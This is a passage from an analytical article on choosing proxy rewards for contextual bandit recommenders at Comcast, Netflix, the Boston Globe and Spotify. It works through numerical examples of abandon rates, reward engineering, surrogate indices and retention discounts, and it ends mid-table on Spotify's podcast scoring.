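5. Around that point, try small additions to the predictions for all three arms, and keep the combination with the best abandon rate.

γ is added only to the no-card arm, so it shifts the threshold at which the bandit shows a card. Suppose the model predicts a reward of −0.30 for the internet card and −0.10 for no card. Without γ, the bandit shows no card. With γ at −0.25, the score for no card falls to −0.35, so the bandit shows the internet card. If another customer's predictions are −0.70 for the card and −0.05 for no card, the same γ lowers the no-card score to −0.30, and the bandit still shows no card.

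This adjustment corrects a model that overvalues the null action by about the same amount for everyone. The team can try hundreds of settings without retraining, and the policy gradient model became usable after the adjustment. The team had given up on training with the abandon rate, but step 5 uses it to help choose the model.

γ can't repair a wrong ranking. In the example with 100 customers, a γ of −0.25 per session lowers the total for no card from −17.5 to −42.5. The bandit then shows the TV card, because its total of −38.5 is higher than the next-best total of −39, and the number of people who leave rises from 30 to 50. Step 5 could lower the TV card's prediction, but it would do so in every context, even for customers whose television is broken. A model trained mainly on clicks also favours customers who would have asked for help anyway, because its reward doesn't isolate how much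 the card changes their chance of staying.

The hand adjustment in step 4 can become a proxy too. Someone decides how many clicks per card to give up for more cards, and that trade-off may not match the effect on the abandon rate. Choosing the best-scoring model also favours models whose estimates are high by chance. If twenty equally good models had independent estimates with a standard deviation of 0.011, the best-scoring one would appear about two percentage points better than it was. Neighbouring values of γ share most of their data, so the overestimate is probably smaller, but a new A/B test on the abandon rate is still the safer basis for a release.

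A good γ can also become outdated. O'Brien and colleagues describe this problem with Twitter's hand-tuned thresholds for sending notifications. Retuning took so much work that the team rarely did it, so a change elsewhere in the system could make a threshold wrong without anyone noticing for a long time. Comcast's data shifted with firmware updates, outages and promotions, so its γ could easily become outdated in the same way.

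Rome and colleagues report that the procedure let them release new versions while improving the abandon rate. They withhold the abandon rates of the models they compared before and after adjustment, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the adjustment.

### Fewer exits, but were customers helped?

*Operationalizing Streaming Telemetry and Machine Learning Model Serving* (Pinckernell and Rome, 2020) reports the main live result. Among customers for whom the model had chosen a card, the team showed the card to one group and withheld it from the other. Showing the card improved the abandon rate by 40%. The paper also reports a click rate about 42% higher than that of simple rules based on telemetry cutoffs, but this is weaker evidence because it compares different time periods, adjusted by a baseline. The paper gives no uncertainty interval for either figure.

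The 40% reduction in the abandon rate applies only to customers the model selected. If their sessions were 5% of the total and otherwise typical, the overall rate would fall by about 2%. The test also can't show whether the model withheld cards from people who needed them.

Pinckernell and Rome's stated broader aims are to improve the customer's experience and reduce calls to customer service. The abandon rate is itself a proxy for these aims. A customer who clicks the card, gets no help and phones Comcast counts as a success, while one who opens the assistant by accident and closes it counts as a failure.

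Microsoft's support bot used a signal closer to the aim. It asked customers whether its answer had solved their problem, and Karampatziakis and colleagues used the response as their main reward. Customers could decline to answer, so this signal also has gaps. The team monitored how often customers asked for a human agent but did not train on this measure. A later paper on the bot, *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021), reports a relative rise of over 12% in problems resolved and a relative fall of over 4% in transfers to a human.

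## Netflix: building a reward for long-term satisfaction

Netflix has to wait much longer than Comcast to observe its target. Comcast could measure the abandon rate within the session, but Netflix's target is retention, the share of members who keep paying for their subscription. As *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) explains, members pay a fee and can then watch as much as they like, so an extra play earns Netflix nothing by itself. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Deep learning for recommender systems* that the value of Netflix's recommender is the amount by which it raises retention.

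Yet Netflix doesn't train its recommender on retention alone. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, a post on the company's technology blog. They treat recommendation as a contextual bandit problem in which a member's visit is the context and the titles are the arms.

### Why not reward retention?

Pan and colleagues give four drawbacks of using retention as the reward. Retention is noisy because it also depends on members' finances, changes in their lives, seasons and marketing campaigns. It is insensitive because it changes only for members who are close to cancelling, so it doesn't register a recommendation that turns a contented member into a delighted one. It is hard to attribute because a member may cancel only after a series of bad recommendations. It is also slow, with one signal per account per month.

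Suppose 2% of members cancel each month and a better recommender lowers that to 1.95%. By the rule of thumb applied to Comcast's abandon rate, an A/B test would need about 1.25 million members in each group to detect the difference. Netflix has enough members for such a test, but the test compares two whole systems. A bandit has to learn which of the many titles it showed each member affected whether they stayed.

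Plays arrive quickly and belong to a particular recommendation, but a reward for plays can favour titles that attract people and then disappoint them. In this invented example, Netflix shows each title to 1,000 members:

| | Title C | Title D |
|---|---|---|
| Members who press play | 120 | 80 |
| Members who finish | 24 | 60 |

A bandit rewarded for plays picks C, perhaps because the poster shows a famous actor who has only a two-minute part, while a bandit rewarded when viewers finish picks D.

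Finishing a show doesn't always mean that a member enjoyed it. Pan and colleagues describe a member who takes several weeks to complete a show and then gives it a thumbs-down. A member who watches only ten minutes of a film may have disliked it or been interrupted by a phone call. Pan and colleagues count finishing a season in one day as a strong sign of enjoyment. They also value discovery, as when someone watches *Squid Game* and goes on to other Korean shows.

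### Reward engineering

Netflix turns such judgments into rewards by a process that Pan and colleagues call reward engineering. Pan's abstract for a Netflix (2024) workshop calls it "reward innovation". It has four steps:

1. Form a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates lasting satisfaction, such as trying a new genre.
2. Define a new proxy reward that includes it. The reward might be 1 for a completed title, plus 0.5 if the member watches something else in that genre within a month.
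3. Train a new bandit policy on past data, scored with the new reward.
4. Compare the new policy with the current one in an A/B test.

The numbers in step 2 are invented. The reward can depend on events that happen weeks after the recommendation, because Netflix needs the reward only for training.

The A/B test in step 4 connects the reward to the goal, so the choice of test metric matters. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) describe tests that compared medium-term engagement as well as retention. Alexandre (2024), in *Learnings from scaling Causal ML at Netflix*, describes a search for a short-term measure that is more sensitive than retention and still predicts it. If Netflix accepts a new reward because such a measure went up, it is using one proxy to validate another. Netflix can partly guard against this with holdback tests. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026)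 reports that Netflix runs these tests periodically on a small fraction of members to measure long-term progress.

Pan and colleagues ask whether Netflix could learn a good reward automatically by correlating behaviour with retention. *GenRec* (2026) describes a newer Netflix ranker, built on a large language model, that partly does this. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of engagement correlates with long-term outcomes, and the ranker's training gives more weight to those with stronger estimated correlations.

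This correlation can mislead, as in the loyal-customer example in the first section, because loyal members may give more thumbs-ups and also stay longer whatever Netflix recommends. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a study of a platform with billions of users, reduces this problem by comparing people who visited equally often at the start and looking for behaviours that predict more frequent visits over five months. These people may still differ in other ways, such as how much free time they will soon have.

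An experiment would be more convincing, but Netflix can't randomly assign members to enjoy a show. Alexandre notes that the behaviour of interest is often difficult to vary, and that pooling past experiments is possible but noisy.

### Predicting feedback that hasn't arrived

Members may take weeks to finish a series, and many never rate it. If Netflix waited for all the feedback, its policy would be out of date and especially bad at recommending new titles. So Pan and colleagues predict the missing feedback and calculate the reward from both observed and predicted values.

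Take an invented reward of 0.2 for a play, 0.5 for completion and 0.3 for a thumbs-up. On the first evening, a member watches two episodes of eight. The prediction model gives her a 60% chance of finishing and a 20% chance of giving a thumbs-up, so the reward is

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56.

Two weeks later she has finished the series but hasn't rated it, and the model now predicts a 30% chance of a thumbs-up. The reward for the same recommendation becomes 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

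This substitution is safe when the reward is a weighted sum. If Netflix instead rewarded only members who finish *and* give a thumbs-up, it would have to predict the two outcomes jointly. Suppose half of members do both and the other half do neither. Multiplying the two separate predictions gives 0.25, but the actual probability of both is 0.5.

The prediction model runs offline during training and can use what the member did after the recommendation, such as watching two episodes in one evening. The policy has to choose a title before any of that happens, so it can use only what Netflix knows when the member arrives. Spotify also learns from partly observed long-term outcomes, but uses them to estimate the value of each podcast.

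Pan and colleagues accept that a prediction made from early behaviour contains no information beyond that behaviour, but they argue that a simple function of thumbs and completions is easier to reason about than a complicated function of viewing patterns. That seems right to me. Netflix can also measure the prediction error, at least for completion, by waiting a few weeks and comparing the predictions with actual completions.

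A model trained on thumbs ratings often can't reliably predict what viewers who didn't rate a title thought of it. If only 10% of viewers rate a series and 80% of those like it, the model may predict 80% approval among the other 90% too, even though most of them may have been lukewarm and not bothered to rate it. An equal error for every title would do little harm, but some titles probably attract enthusiastic raters more than others, and the policy would learn to favour those titles.

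### Why do better models fail in A/B tests?

Steck and colleagues found that deep-learning models sometimes scored much better than older models on historical data but showed no gain in an A/B test. In rare cases the new model did worse. Pan and colleagues report that flat or negative results are common, and say the usual cause is a proxy reward that is not fully aligned with long-term satisfaction. On this view, the model has become better at pursuing the wrong target. Steck and colleagues explain that powerful models would suffer most because they solve the problem they are given more accurately, even when it is the wrong one.

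They also list other causes. A recommender trains on what members did with the titles an earlier recommender showed them, and members are more likely to play what the page displays prominently. A new model can therefore score well by predicting which titles the old system displayed prominently. The old data may also differ from the situations in which the new model will be used.

The offline score can be a poor guide to A/B test results. Pan and colleagues mention AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example, such as a recommendation that led to a play, above a random negative one. AUC can rise because the model has become better at distinguishing heavy viewers from light ones. If each member still gets the same titles in the same order, that improvement has no effect in the A/B test, whatever the reward.

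These explanations predict different results if Netflix looks at the proxy reward in the A/B test as well as the long-term measure:

| Cause | Proxy reward in the A/B test | Long-term measure |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is misaligned | Rises | Flat or falls |
| The logs were biased | Doesn't rise as predicted | Flat or falls |
| The offline score rose without better choices | Flat | Flat |
| The gain is real but too small to detect | Rises | Appears flat |

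Netflix's two accounts don't provide this comparison, so the company's interpretation is plausible but unproven. Some of its other evidence suggests that biased logs were part of the problem. Steck and colleagues found that bandits with some random exploration were very effective in online tests, because the randomness and recorded propensities produce cleaner training data. They also trained on titles that members found through search. This partly breaks the loop without showing anyone a random title, though it is hard to tell how much of the loop remains.

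Pan and colleagues propose keeping the improved model and refining the reward until the A/B test is positive. This may work, but a positive result doesn't prove that the old reward was the problem, because the winner among many candidates may just be lucky, as with Comcast's models. If a team tested twenty rewards that made no difference, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one.

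### Rewarding the added effect

Netflix had worked on a different flaw in the play rate some years earlier. *A Multi-Armed Bandit Framework for Recommendations at Netflix* (Kawale and Chow), from when Netflix had about 117 million members, compares two policies for choosing the single title promoted on the billboard, the large banner at the top of the homepage. The first policy picks the title the member is most likely to play, and the second picks the title whose chance of being played rises most when it appears on the billboard.

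The two can disagree because members can also reach a title through search or another row of the homepage. In this invented example, the title is either on the billboard or not:

| | Plays if shown | Plays if not shown | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title A | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Title B | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

B has the larger added effect, even though A has the higher play rate. For every 1,000 members, showing A leads to 550 plays in total (500 of A and 50 of B), while showing B leads to 650 (450 of A and 200 of B).

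This assumes that watching one title doesn't replace watching another. If 120 of the 150 extra viewers of B would otherwise have watched A, showing B produces only 530 plays. So the effect of showing a title on its own plays can differ from the effect on total viewing, and both can differ from the effect on satisfaction.

Added effects are also harder to estimate, because each is the difference between two play rates and includes the error in both. If 1,000 members are shown A and another 1,000 are not, the 95% interval for the 5-point effect extends about 4.4 points either side. Learning these effects requires some randomness in who sees the billboard. Kawale and Chow used logs in which the system had picked the title uniformly at random from a pool of candidates.

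They used those logs for off-policy evaluation of both policies. The policy that maximised plays had the higher estimated take rate (plays per recommendation), as expected from the example, where A beats B on take rate. The added-effect policy promoted lesser-known titles, which led to somewhat fewer plays on the billboard.

Online take rates followed the offline pattern, which supports using random logs to predict them. The added-effect policy also shifted viewing among the candidate titles, but Kawale and Chow do not report any effect on total viewing or retention, so it is unclear whether members were better off. More recent research suggests that moderately popular titles with strong niches, which are more like B than A, gain most from a recommendation, according to the researcher Guy Aridor in Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*

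### When a message is worth sending

Netflix has also applied the added-effect idea to emails and notifications, where sending nothing is an option. Huang (2020), in *Building a Personalized Messaging System at Netflix*, describes a system that sends a message only if it predicts higher satisfaction with the message than without it. To learn the effect of messages, the system randomly varies which ones members get and how often. It then adds messages to a member's set one at a time, as long as each one's added effect is above a threshold.

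The threshold represents the burden of interrupting a member. Suppose three messages would raise the chance of a satisfying visit by 3, 2 and 0.4 percentage points. With the threshold at 1 point, the system sends the first two. If the threshold is too low, members get messages that barely help, and the damage may appear only months later, when members stop reading the messages. Huang recommends A/B tests to evaluate a policy's long-term effects but gives no results.

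Meta (2022) reported that, after a similar change to Instagram notifications, a model that targeted those with the largest added effects sent substantially fewer than one based on click rates, with no decline in engagement. Meta fixed the share of notifications to send and chose those with the highest estimated effects. This keeps the volume steady, but a fixed share of 30%, for example, means sending 30% even on a day when only 10% would help. Sending only the notifications whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold avoids this but makes the volume less predictable.

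### Does staying mean being satisfied?

Retention, which this section has so far treated as the goal, is itself an imperfect measure of satisfaction. One member may keep paying because they forgot to cancel, while another may subscribe for one series, love it and then leave. A policy that maximised retention could also recommend a long series that a member quite likes over a film they would love, because the series takes three months to finish.

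*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a deeper problem with engagement. It considers a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Users choose partly by deliberation and partly on impulse, and impulse can keep them watching after they would rather have stopped. The platform then mistakes a long session for a satisfying one.

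In a simplified version with invented numbers, each episode a member planned to watch is worth 3 units more to her than anything else she could do that evening. Each further episode she watches on impulse is worth 2 units less than going to bed.

| | Planned episodes | Impulsive episodes | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Shows with more cliffhangers | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
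| Shows that suit her better | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Still more cliffhangers | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

In this model, engagement and welfare both rise when the platform finds shows that suit the viewer better. With cliffhangers, engagement rises but welfare falls. A bandit rewarded for episodes watched receives the same reward in the second and third rows, and the highest reward in the fourth. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement can climb steadily in this way until users abruptly quit.

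If the member cancels once her net benefit falls below zero, retention reflects the harm in the last row. It doesn't reflect the drop from 4 to 2, because she isn't yet close to leaving. Retention is a poor training signal for the same reason. Still, cancelling is usually more deliberate than letting the next episode play, so retention seems to me a better guide to welfare than viewing time.

The model also gives reason to doubt some of the signals in Netflix's reward. A viewer who finishes a season in a day could have planned to watch three episodes and watched the other five on impulse. *GenRec* warns that a ranker may recommend binge-watching too much at the expense of discovery.

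Ratings might help to separate the two, but people disagree about what ratings mean. Under its old five-star system, Netflix found that some members rated titles they aspired to watch higher than titles they watched. Quartz reports that the thumbs ratings that replaced the stars agreed more closely with what people played, which Netflix considered an improvement. It was an improvement if the stars reflected only a wish to seem cultured, but if they showed what members would have chosen on reflection, the change made ratings less useful for detecting viewing that members regret.

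## The Boston Globe: choosing discounts for long-term revenue

*The Boston Globe* tried to keep its digital subscribers by offering them discounts. A discount lowers revenue at once and may take many months to pay for itself. The Globe cared about revenue over three years but had to choose its next round of offers much sooner. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted three-year revenue from what subscribers did in the six months after an offer, and trained a policy on that prediction.

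### Two rounds of offers

In the first experiment, in August 2018, 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers automatically received a price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The rest received no offer.

The second, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and had six offers: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card, a price of $5.99 for four weeks, and prices of $5.99, $4.99 or $3.99 for eight weeks. The team sent 5,688 people one offer each, and those offered a discount had a day to claim it by clicking a button. The system was thus a contextual bandit that learned in two large batches. Its context included a subscriber's zip code, billing history and reading habits.

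With no earlier experiment to guide them, the team gave subscribers a higher chance of the first discount if a model predicted that they would soon cancel. A discount can lower a 10% risk of leaving by at most ten percentage points, so the largest possible benefits were among high-risk subscribers. The team also added random noise to the risk scores and capped the chance of a discount at 50%, so any subscriber could either get the discount or not. For over 80% of subscribers, the chance was below 2%.

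### Why early revenue misleads

The first discount took $1.94 off the weekly price for eight weeks, so it cost up to 8 × $1.94 = $15.52 per subscriber. It pays for itself if it keeps subscribers for an average of $15.52 / $6.93 ≈ 2.2 extra weeks at full price.

This assumes that everyone would have stayed for the eight weeks anyway, that serving one more subscriber costs nothing, and that a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar today. The average also includes people whom the discount doesn't affect, so if it changes the decision of only one subscriber in twenty, that person has to stay about 45 weeks longer.

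Suppose 100 subscribers get the discount. Ten of them would have cancelled after week 8 but now stay until week 34, and the discount makes no difference to the other 90.

| Weeks since the offer | Cost of discounts | Extra payments | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $1,552 | $0 | −$1,552 |
| 26 | $1,552 | $1,247 | −$305 |
| 34 | $1,552 | $1,802 | +$250 |

A bandit rewarded with revenue would reject this discount even after six months. But the ten people are still subscribed then, and the Globe knows from its records how much such subscribers usually go on to pay.

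### Building the surrogate index

Yang and colleagues used those records to build a surrogate index, following a method by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues:

1. Take past subscribers with three years of revenue records. For the first experiment, these records came from 2015–2018.
2. For each, collect the starting characteristics X and the early outcomes S. Here S was six months of revenue and the number of articles read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections.
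3. Fit a model of E[Y | S, X], the average three-year revenue Y of subscribers with those characteristics and early outcomes.
4. Six months after the experiment begins, apply the model to everyone in it and use the prediction as the reward.

The model doesn't take the offer itself as an input. A discount can raise the index only by changing what subscribers pay or read in the first six months. In this invented example, the early outcomes fall into three groups:

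| After six months | Past subscribers' three-year revenue | Share without discount | Share with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribed, reads often | $900 | 48% | 50% |
| Subscribed, reads rarely | $600 | 34% | 36% |
| Cancelled | $90 | 18% | 14% |

The predicted revenue is about $652 without the discount and $679 with it. Subtracting the $15.52 cost leaves a gain of about $11 per subscriber.

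### What can break the index

The index gives the right average effect under three assumptions. The simplest is that subscribers with the same X are assigned to arms at random, with a nonzero probability for each arm. The experiments satisfied this assumption by design.

Surrogacy is Prentice's condition from the first section, applied to several early outcomes at once. Once S and X are known, the arm must not help to predict Y. This fails if a discount has effects that don't show in the first six months. For example, subscribers might learn to expect a discount and threaten to cancel a year later unless they get another. The index would then overstate the discount's value.

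Comparability requires that subscribers with the same S and X have the same distribution of long-term revenue in the historical data and in the experiment. Changing the definition of reading an article would violate this. An offer that gets casual subscribers to read a section that only devoted subscribers used to read might also violate it. The discount itself could too, because a $15 dip in revenue in the historical data may come from people who threatened to cancel and got a lower price. If the model learned to predict lower long-term revenue after such a dip, it would undervalue subscribers who got the discount without asking.

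Collecting more early outcomes makes it less likely that the index misses an effect, but it doesn't remove hidden differences between people. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that these differences can make surrogacy fail even when the whole long-term effect passes through the early outcomes.

Suppose 80 of 100 subscribers would stay for six months without a discount, and such people usually go on to pay another $600 each. The discount keeps ten more, but these ten care less about the paper and pay only $50 each before leaving. The index estimates the gain as 10 × $600 = $6,000, or $4,448 after subtracting the $1,552 cost of the discounts. The true gain is 10 × $50 = $500, so the discounts lose $1,052.

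Kallus and Mao (2020) write in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* that strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice". They use early outcomes only to make estimates more precise when some long-term outcomes are also available. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index for data with hidden differences of this kind.

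Yang and colleagues also give a limit on the bias when surrogacy fails:

|bias| ≤ (SD of Y / SD of A) × √[(1 − R²_Y)(1 − R²_A)]

Here A is 1 for subscribers who get the offer and 0 for others, and each R² is the share of the variation in Y or A that the early outcomes explain. Suppose half of subscribers get the offer, the standard deviation of three-year revenue is $400, and the early outcomes explain 80% of the variation in revenue and 1% of the variation in A. The bias could still be as large as $356 per subscriber, which is far more than any plausible gain from a discount.

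To choose the better of two arms, a policy needs only the correct sign of the difference between them, as explained in the first section. But a discount loses a little money on many people and makes a little on others, so even a small bias in the index could flip the sign. Yang and colleagues therefore wanted to test the index against real outcomes.

### From predictions to offers

The team used the doubly robust method, with the index as the reward, to learn whom to treat. The method scores each arm for each subscriber using the prediction q of a model fitted to the experiment. For the arm the subscriber actually got, it adds the prediction error divided by the propensity.

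Suppose the model predicts that a subscriber's index value will be $650 without the discount and $665 with it. She had a 10% chance of getting the discount, got it, and had an index value of $670 six months later. Her score for the discount is 665 + (670 − 665) / 0.1 = $715, which is $65 more than her score for no offer. If she had cancelled and her index value were $90, the score would be −$5,085. Individual scores are noisy, but the errors tend to cancel out over many similar subscribers.

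Yang and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from X which arm has the higher score, weighting each mistake by the difference in dollars between the two scores. They fitted q for each subscriber without using that subscriber's data, and held back 20% of subscribers to evaluate the resulting policy. That policy would have treated 21% of the subscribers in the first experiment.

For the second experiment, the team added exploration through bootstrapped Thompson sampling, the resampling method from the first section. If 30 of 100 resampled copies of the data favoured treating a subscriber, her chance of an offer was 30%. The team then rescaled these chances to keep the total number of offers near 6,000. Subscribers for whom the evidence was unclear could therefore end up in either group. Because five of the six offers were new, the policy decided only who got an offer, and the team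 chose which offer each person got uniformly at random.

Exploration also let the team check whether old results still held. Both experiments included a discount to $4.99, but its effects in the first and sixth months looked different between the two, so the team trained the next policy only on data from the second. The newspaper's market may have changed, but the difference could also be because subscribers had to click to claim the discount in the second experiment.

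### How did the policy compare with the alternatives?

Yang and colleagues did their analysis before three years had passed, so they could not train a policy on true three-year revenue. Instead, they used 18-month revenue, from August 2018 to February 2020, as the goal and rebuilt the index to predict it.

| Policy trained on | Result in actual 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Index with one month of early data | No detectable gain over treating nobody |
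| Index with two to six months of early data | Significant gain over treating nobody |
| Early revenue itself, from one to six months | No detectable gain over treating nobody |
| Index with six months of early data | $8 less per subscriber than a policy trained on actual 18-month revenue (95% interval from $24 less to $5 more) |

Two months of early data were enough to produce a detectable gain. One month is too short because the discount lasts eight weeks, so nobody has reacted to the return of the full price. Spotify instead combines imperfect early signals with later ones as they arrive.

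An index built only from early revenue performed about as well as one that also used reading data, although using early revenue directly as the reward brought no detectable gain. Both rewards use the same revenue data, but the index converts it into a forecast of long-term revenue, so a subscriber who is still paying in month six counts for much more than one month's fee.

The comparison with the true outcome is less reassuring than it looks, because the held-back data included only about 160 people who got the discount, if the split was random. Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from using the index, but $24 per subscriber would be a large loss here, since the scale for the index policies' gains ends at about $15 in the 2020 version of their paper.

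The index policy and the policy trained on actual revenue agreed on 72% of subscribers, but they would have agreed on about 67% (0.21² + 0.79²) if each had treated 21% of subscribers at random. A policy trained on the true outcome is also not necessarily the best one available. *Doing More with Less* finds that training on long-term outcomes can fail to improve them, particularly when the outcome is the sum of many repeated actions, such as purchases.

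### The $4–5 million estimate

Based on the index, the policy learned from the first experiment would raise three-year revenue by $40 per subscriber compared with treating nobody (95% interval $10 to $75), or $1.7 million in total. The policy from the second experiment would raise it by $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50), or $2.8 million in total. The two totals add up to the $4–5 million that Yang and colleagues report.

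The Globe did not earn this money during the experiments. The first policy would have treated about 9,000 subscribers, but only 806 got the discount. The second would have treated about 73,000, but 5,688 got an offer. The intervals also leave out error from failed assumptions. The three-year period included the pandemic, which the historical records could not reflect.

In the first experiment, however, the discount's average effect on actual revenue from the people who got it was still negative after 18 months. The policy could be profitable despite this, because the experiment deliberately included people whom the policy would not have chosen.

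The second experiment shows how much the choice of reward matters. The effects in this table come from data up to February 2020:

| Offer | Maximum cost | Change in cancellations | Change in revenue so far | Share under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | – | – | – | 23% |
| Thank-you email | $0 | −1.2 points | +$0.91 | 25% |
| $5.99 for 4 weeks | $3.76 | −2.2 points | −$2.00 | 27% |
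| $5.99 for 8 weeks | $7.52 | −2.5 points | −$4.99 | 25% |
| $4.99 for 8 weeks | $15.52 | −0.5 points | −$14.06 | under 1% |
| $20 gift card | $20.00 | −2.0 points | −$18.21 | under 1% |
| $3.99 for 8 weeks | $23.52 | −1.6 points | −$22.03 | under 1% |

Judged by early revenue, the thank-you email does best on average, and every discount looks like a loss. The policy trained on the index gives about half of subscribers one of the two smallest discounts.

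Surprisingly, the smallest discounts also reduced cancellations most. Yang and colleagues report standard errors of 0.3 percentage points, but with only about 950 people per offer and a cancellation rate near 10%, the errors should be about one point. The ranking of the offers by cancellation rate is therefore quite uncertain.

### Retention, revenue or lifetime value?

The 2020 version of the paper calls revenue and cancellations equivalent for a subscription business, because revenue is the price multiplied by the number of people still paying. That holds only if every arm has the same price. In this invented example, each extra point of one-year retention brings in $7 over three years:

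| Arm | Subscribed after a year | Eight-week revenue | Three-year revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 80% | $55 | $700 |
| $5.99 for 4 weeks | 82% | $52 | $710 |
| $3.99 for 8 weeks | 83% | $32 | $697 |

A bandit rewarded for retention picks the largest discount because the reward leaves out the discount's cost. It makes no offer when rewarded for eight-week revenue, and picks the small discount when rewarded for three-year revenue. Rotterdam School of Management describes a model that estimates how much longer customers would stay and how much more they would spend because of an offer, and uses these estimates to decide how many customers to target. In two field experiments, this approach was significantly more profitable than the usual ones.

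Another possible reward is customer lifetime value, the sum of a customer's expected future payments, usually with later payments given less weight. If a firm assumes a formula for how cancellations continue, it can calculate this value without observing any long-term outcomes. The surrogate index needs historical records that cover the whole period, but it doesn't need such a formula.

The formula can overstate the value of a discount when some subscribers are more likely to leave than others. Suppose subscribers pay $30 a month, and half of them have a 20% chance of leaving each month while the other half have a 1% chance. A model that assumes the same risk for everyone would use the first month's average of 10.5% and value a subscriber at 30 / 0.105 ≈ $286. But the discount mostly retains people from the half more likely to leave, who are worth 30 / 0.20 = $150 each. If it retains 8% of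 those who get it, the model predicts a gain of about $23 per discount, while the real gain is $12. If each discount costs $15.52, the model recommends it even though it loses money.

A more detailed formula would help if the firm could tell the two groups apart. Yang and colleagues also suggest using a lifetime-value prediction, where one exists, as one of the early outcomes in a surrogate index.

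### People at risk and people an offer can change

Firms often send retention offers to the customers most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) argued that firms should instead choose the customers whose behaviour the offer would change most. She used experiments at a wireless company in the Middle East, which offered extra credit by text message, and at a North American membership organisation, which added a gift to its renewal letter.

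Targeting customers by response instead of risk reduced cancellations by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers raised cancellations. The comparison comes from simulations based on the field data (Grewal 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*), not from running the two policies side by side.

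*Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) uses marketers' names for groups of customers. "Lost causes" leave whatever the firm does, while "sleeping dogs" leave because the firm contacted them. If a firm rewards its retention team for the share of targeted customers who stay, the team scores highest by contacting "sure things", who would have stayed anyway. The offer increases retention most among "persuadables", but some of them still leave, which lowers the team's score.

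Retention efforts do seem to drive away some customers, known as "sleeping dogs". In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016), 10% of customers whom a company encouraged to switch to cheaper plans left within three months, compared with 6% of those it didn't encourage. In another experiment, *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) found that retention messages backfired with the customers at highest risk. A policy that contacted only 6.47% of customers did better than contacting everyone or no one.

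At the Globe, the strongest predictor of cancelling was the status of a subscriber's credit card, and expired cards accounted for over a quarter of cancellations. A reminder to update the card would probably help these subscribers more than a discount.

The learned policy offered the discount more often to the riskiest subscribers, but it offered it even more often to some people at very low risk. Retention alone doesn't easily explain these low-risk offers. If someone has a 1% chance of leaving within six months, the discount can raise six-month retention by at most one percentage point. Three years at full price comes to about $1,081, so that point is worth at most $11, less than the discount costs. The offer may have made these people read more, which could raise the index, or the pattern may be noise from a group in which few got the discount.

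### Later tests of surrogate indices

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested simple indices that used 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days. The test covered 1,098 arms from 200 Netflix experiments. The statistical conclusions agreed with those from the full 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the arms Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant gain over the full period, and these made up 65% of all arms with such a gain. None of the arms it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

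The 95% agreement figure makes the index look better than it is. About 79% of arms had no significant effect over 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would agree 79% of the time. The index found no effect in about 86.5% of arms, which implies disagreement on at least 7.5% of them, so the true agreement may be slightly below 95%. The 63-day outcome also includes the 14 days used to predict it, which make up more than a fifth of the period.

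*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a 21-month experiment that varied the number of advertisements on the music service Pandora. Observational estimates of the long-term effect were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with elaborate statistical controls. The effects after a year could be more than twice those after two months, so a short trial would have missed much of the damage or benefit.

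Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants thought short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, and that it is often hard to find a better proxy than the short-term version of the goal. Two organisations reported that even biased indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome. The participants saw more risk of a reversal in some pricing experiments, changes to content quality, and games that charge players too aggressively.

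Early results worked well as a proxy at Netflix but not at the Globe, possibly because the Globe was testing discounts. Netflix's experiments compared recommendation algorithms, which don't reduce what members pay in the first weeks. A discount does, so its early effect on revenue is negative even when it increases revenue in the long run.

The workshop's participants generally preferred indices learned from past experiments, because these avoid the hidden differences in historical data. But such an index needs many long experiments, which few platforms have, and the Globe had run only two.

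## Spotify: finding podcasts that listeners return to

Spotify, an audio streaming service, used to rank podcasts for its home screen by how likely a user was to try each show. A neural network estimated this likelihood from the user's tastes, the show and the context, such as the time of day. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) explain in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that this ranking is flawed because the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to.

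The new ranking multiplies the old estimate by a forecast of how long the listening will last:

score = P(discovery | impression) × E[active days over 60 days | discovery]

An impression is one appearance of the show on a user's screen. A discovery is the first time the user listens to it, and an active day is any day on which they listen, including the day of discovery. Take two invented shows:

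| | Chance of discovery | Expected active days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
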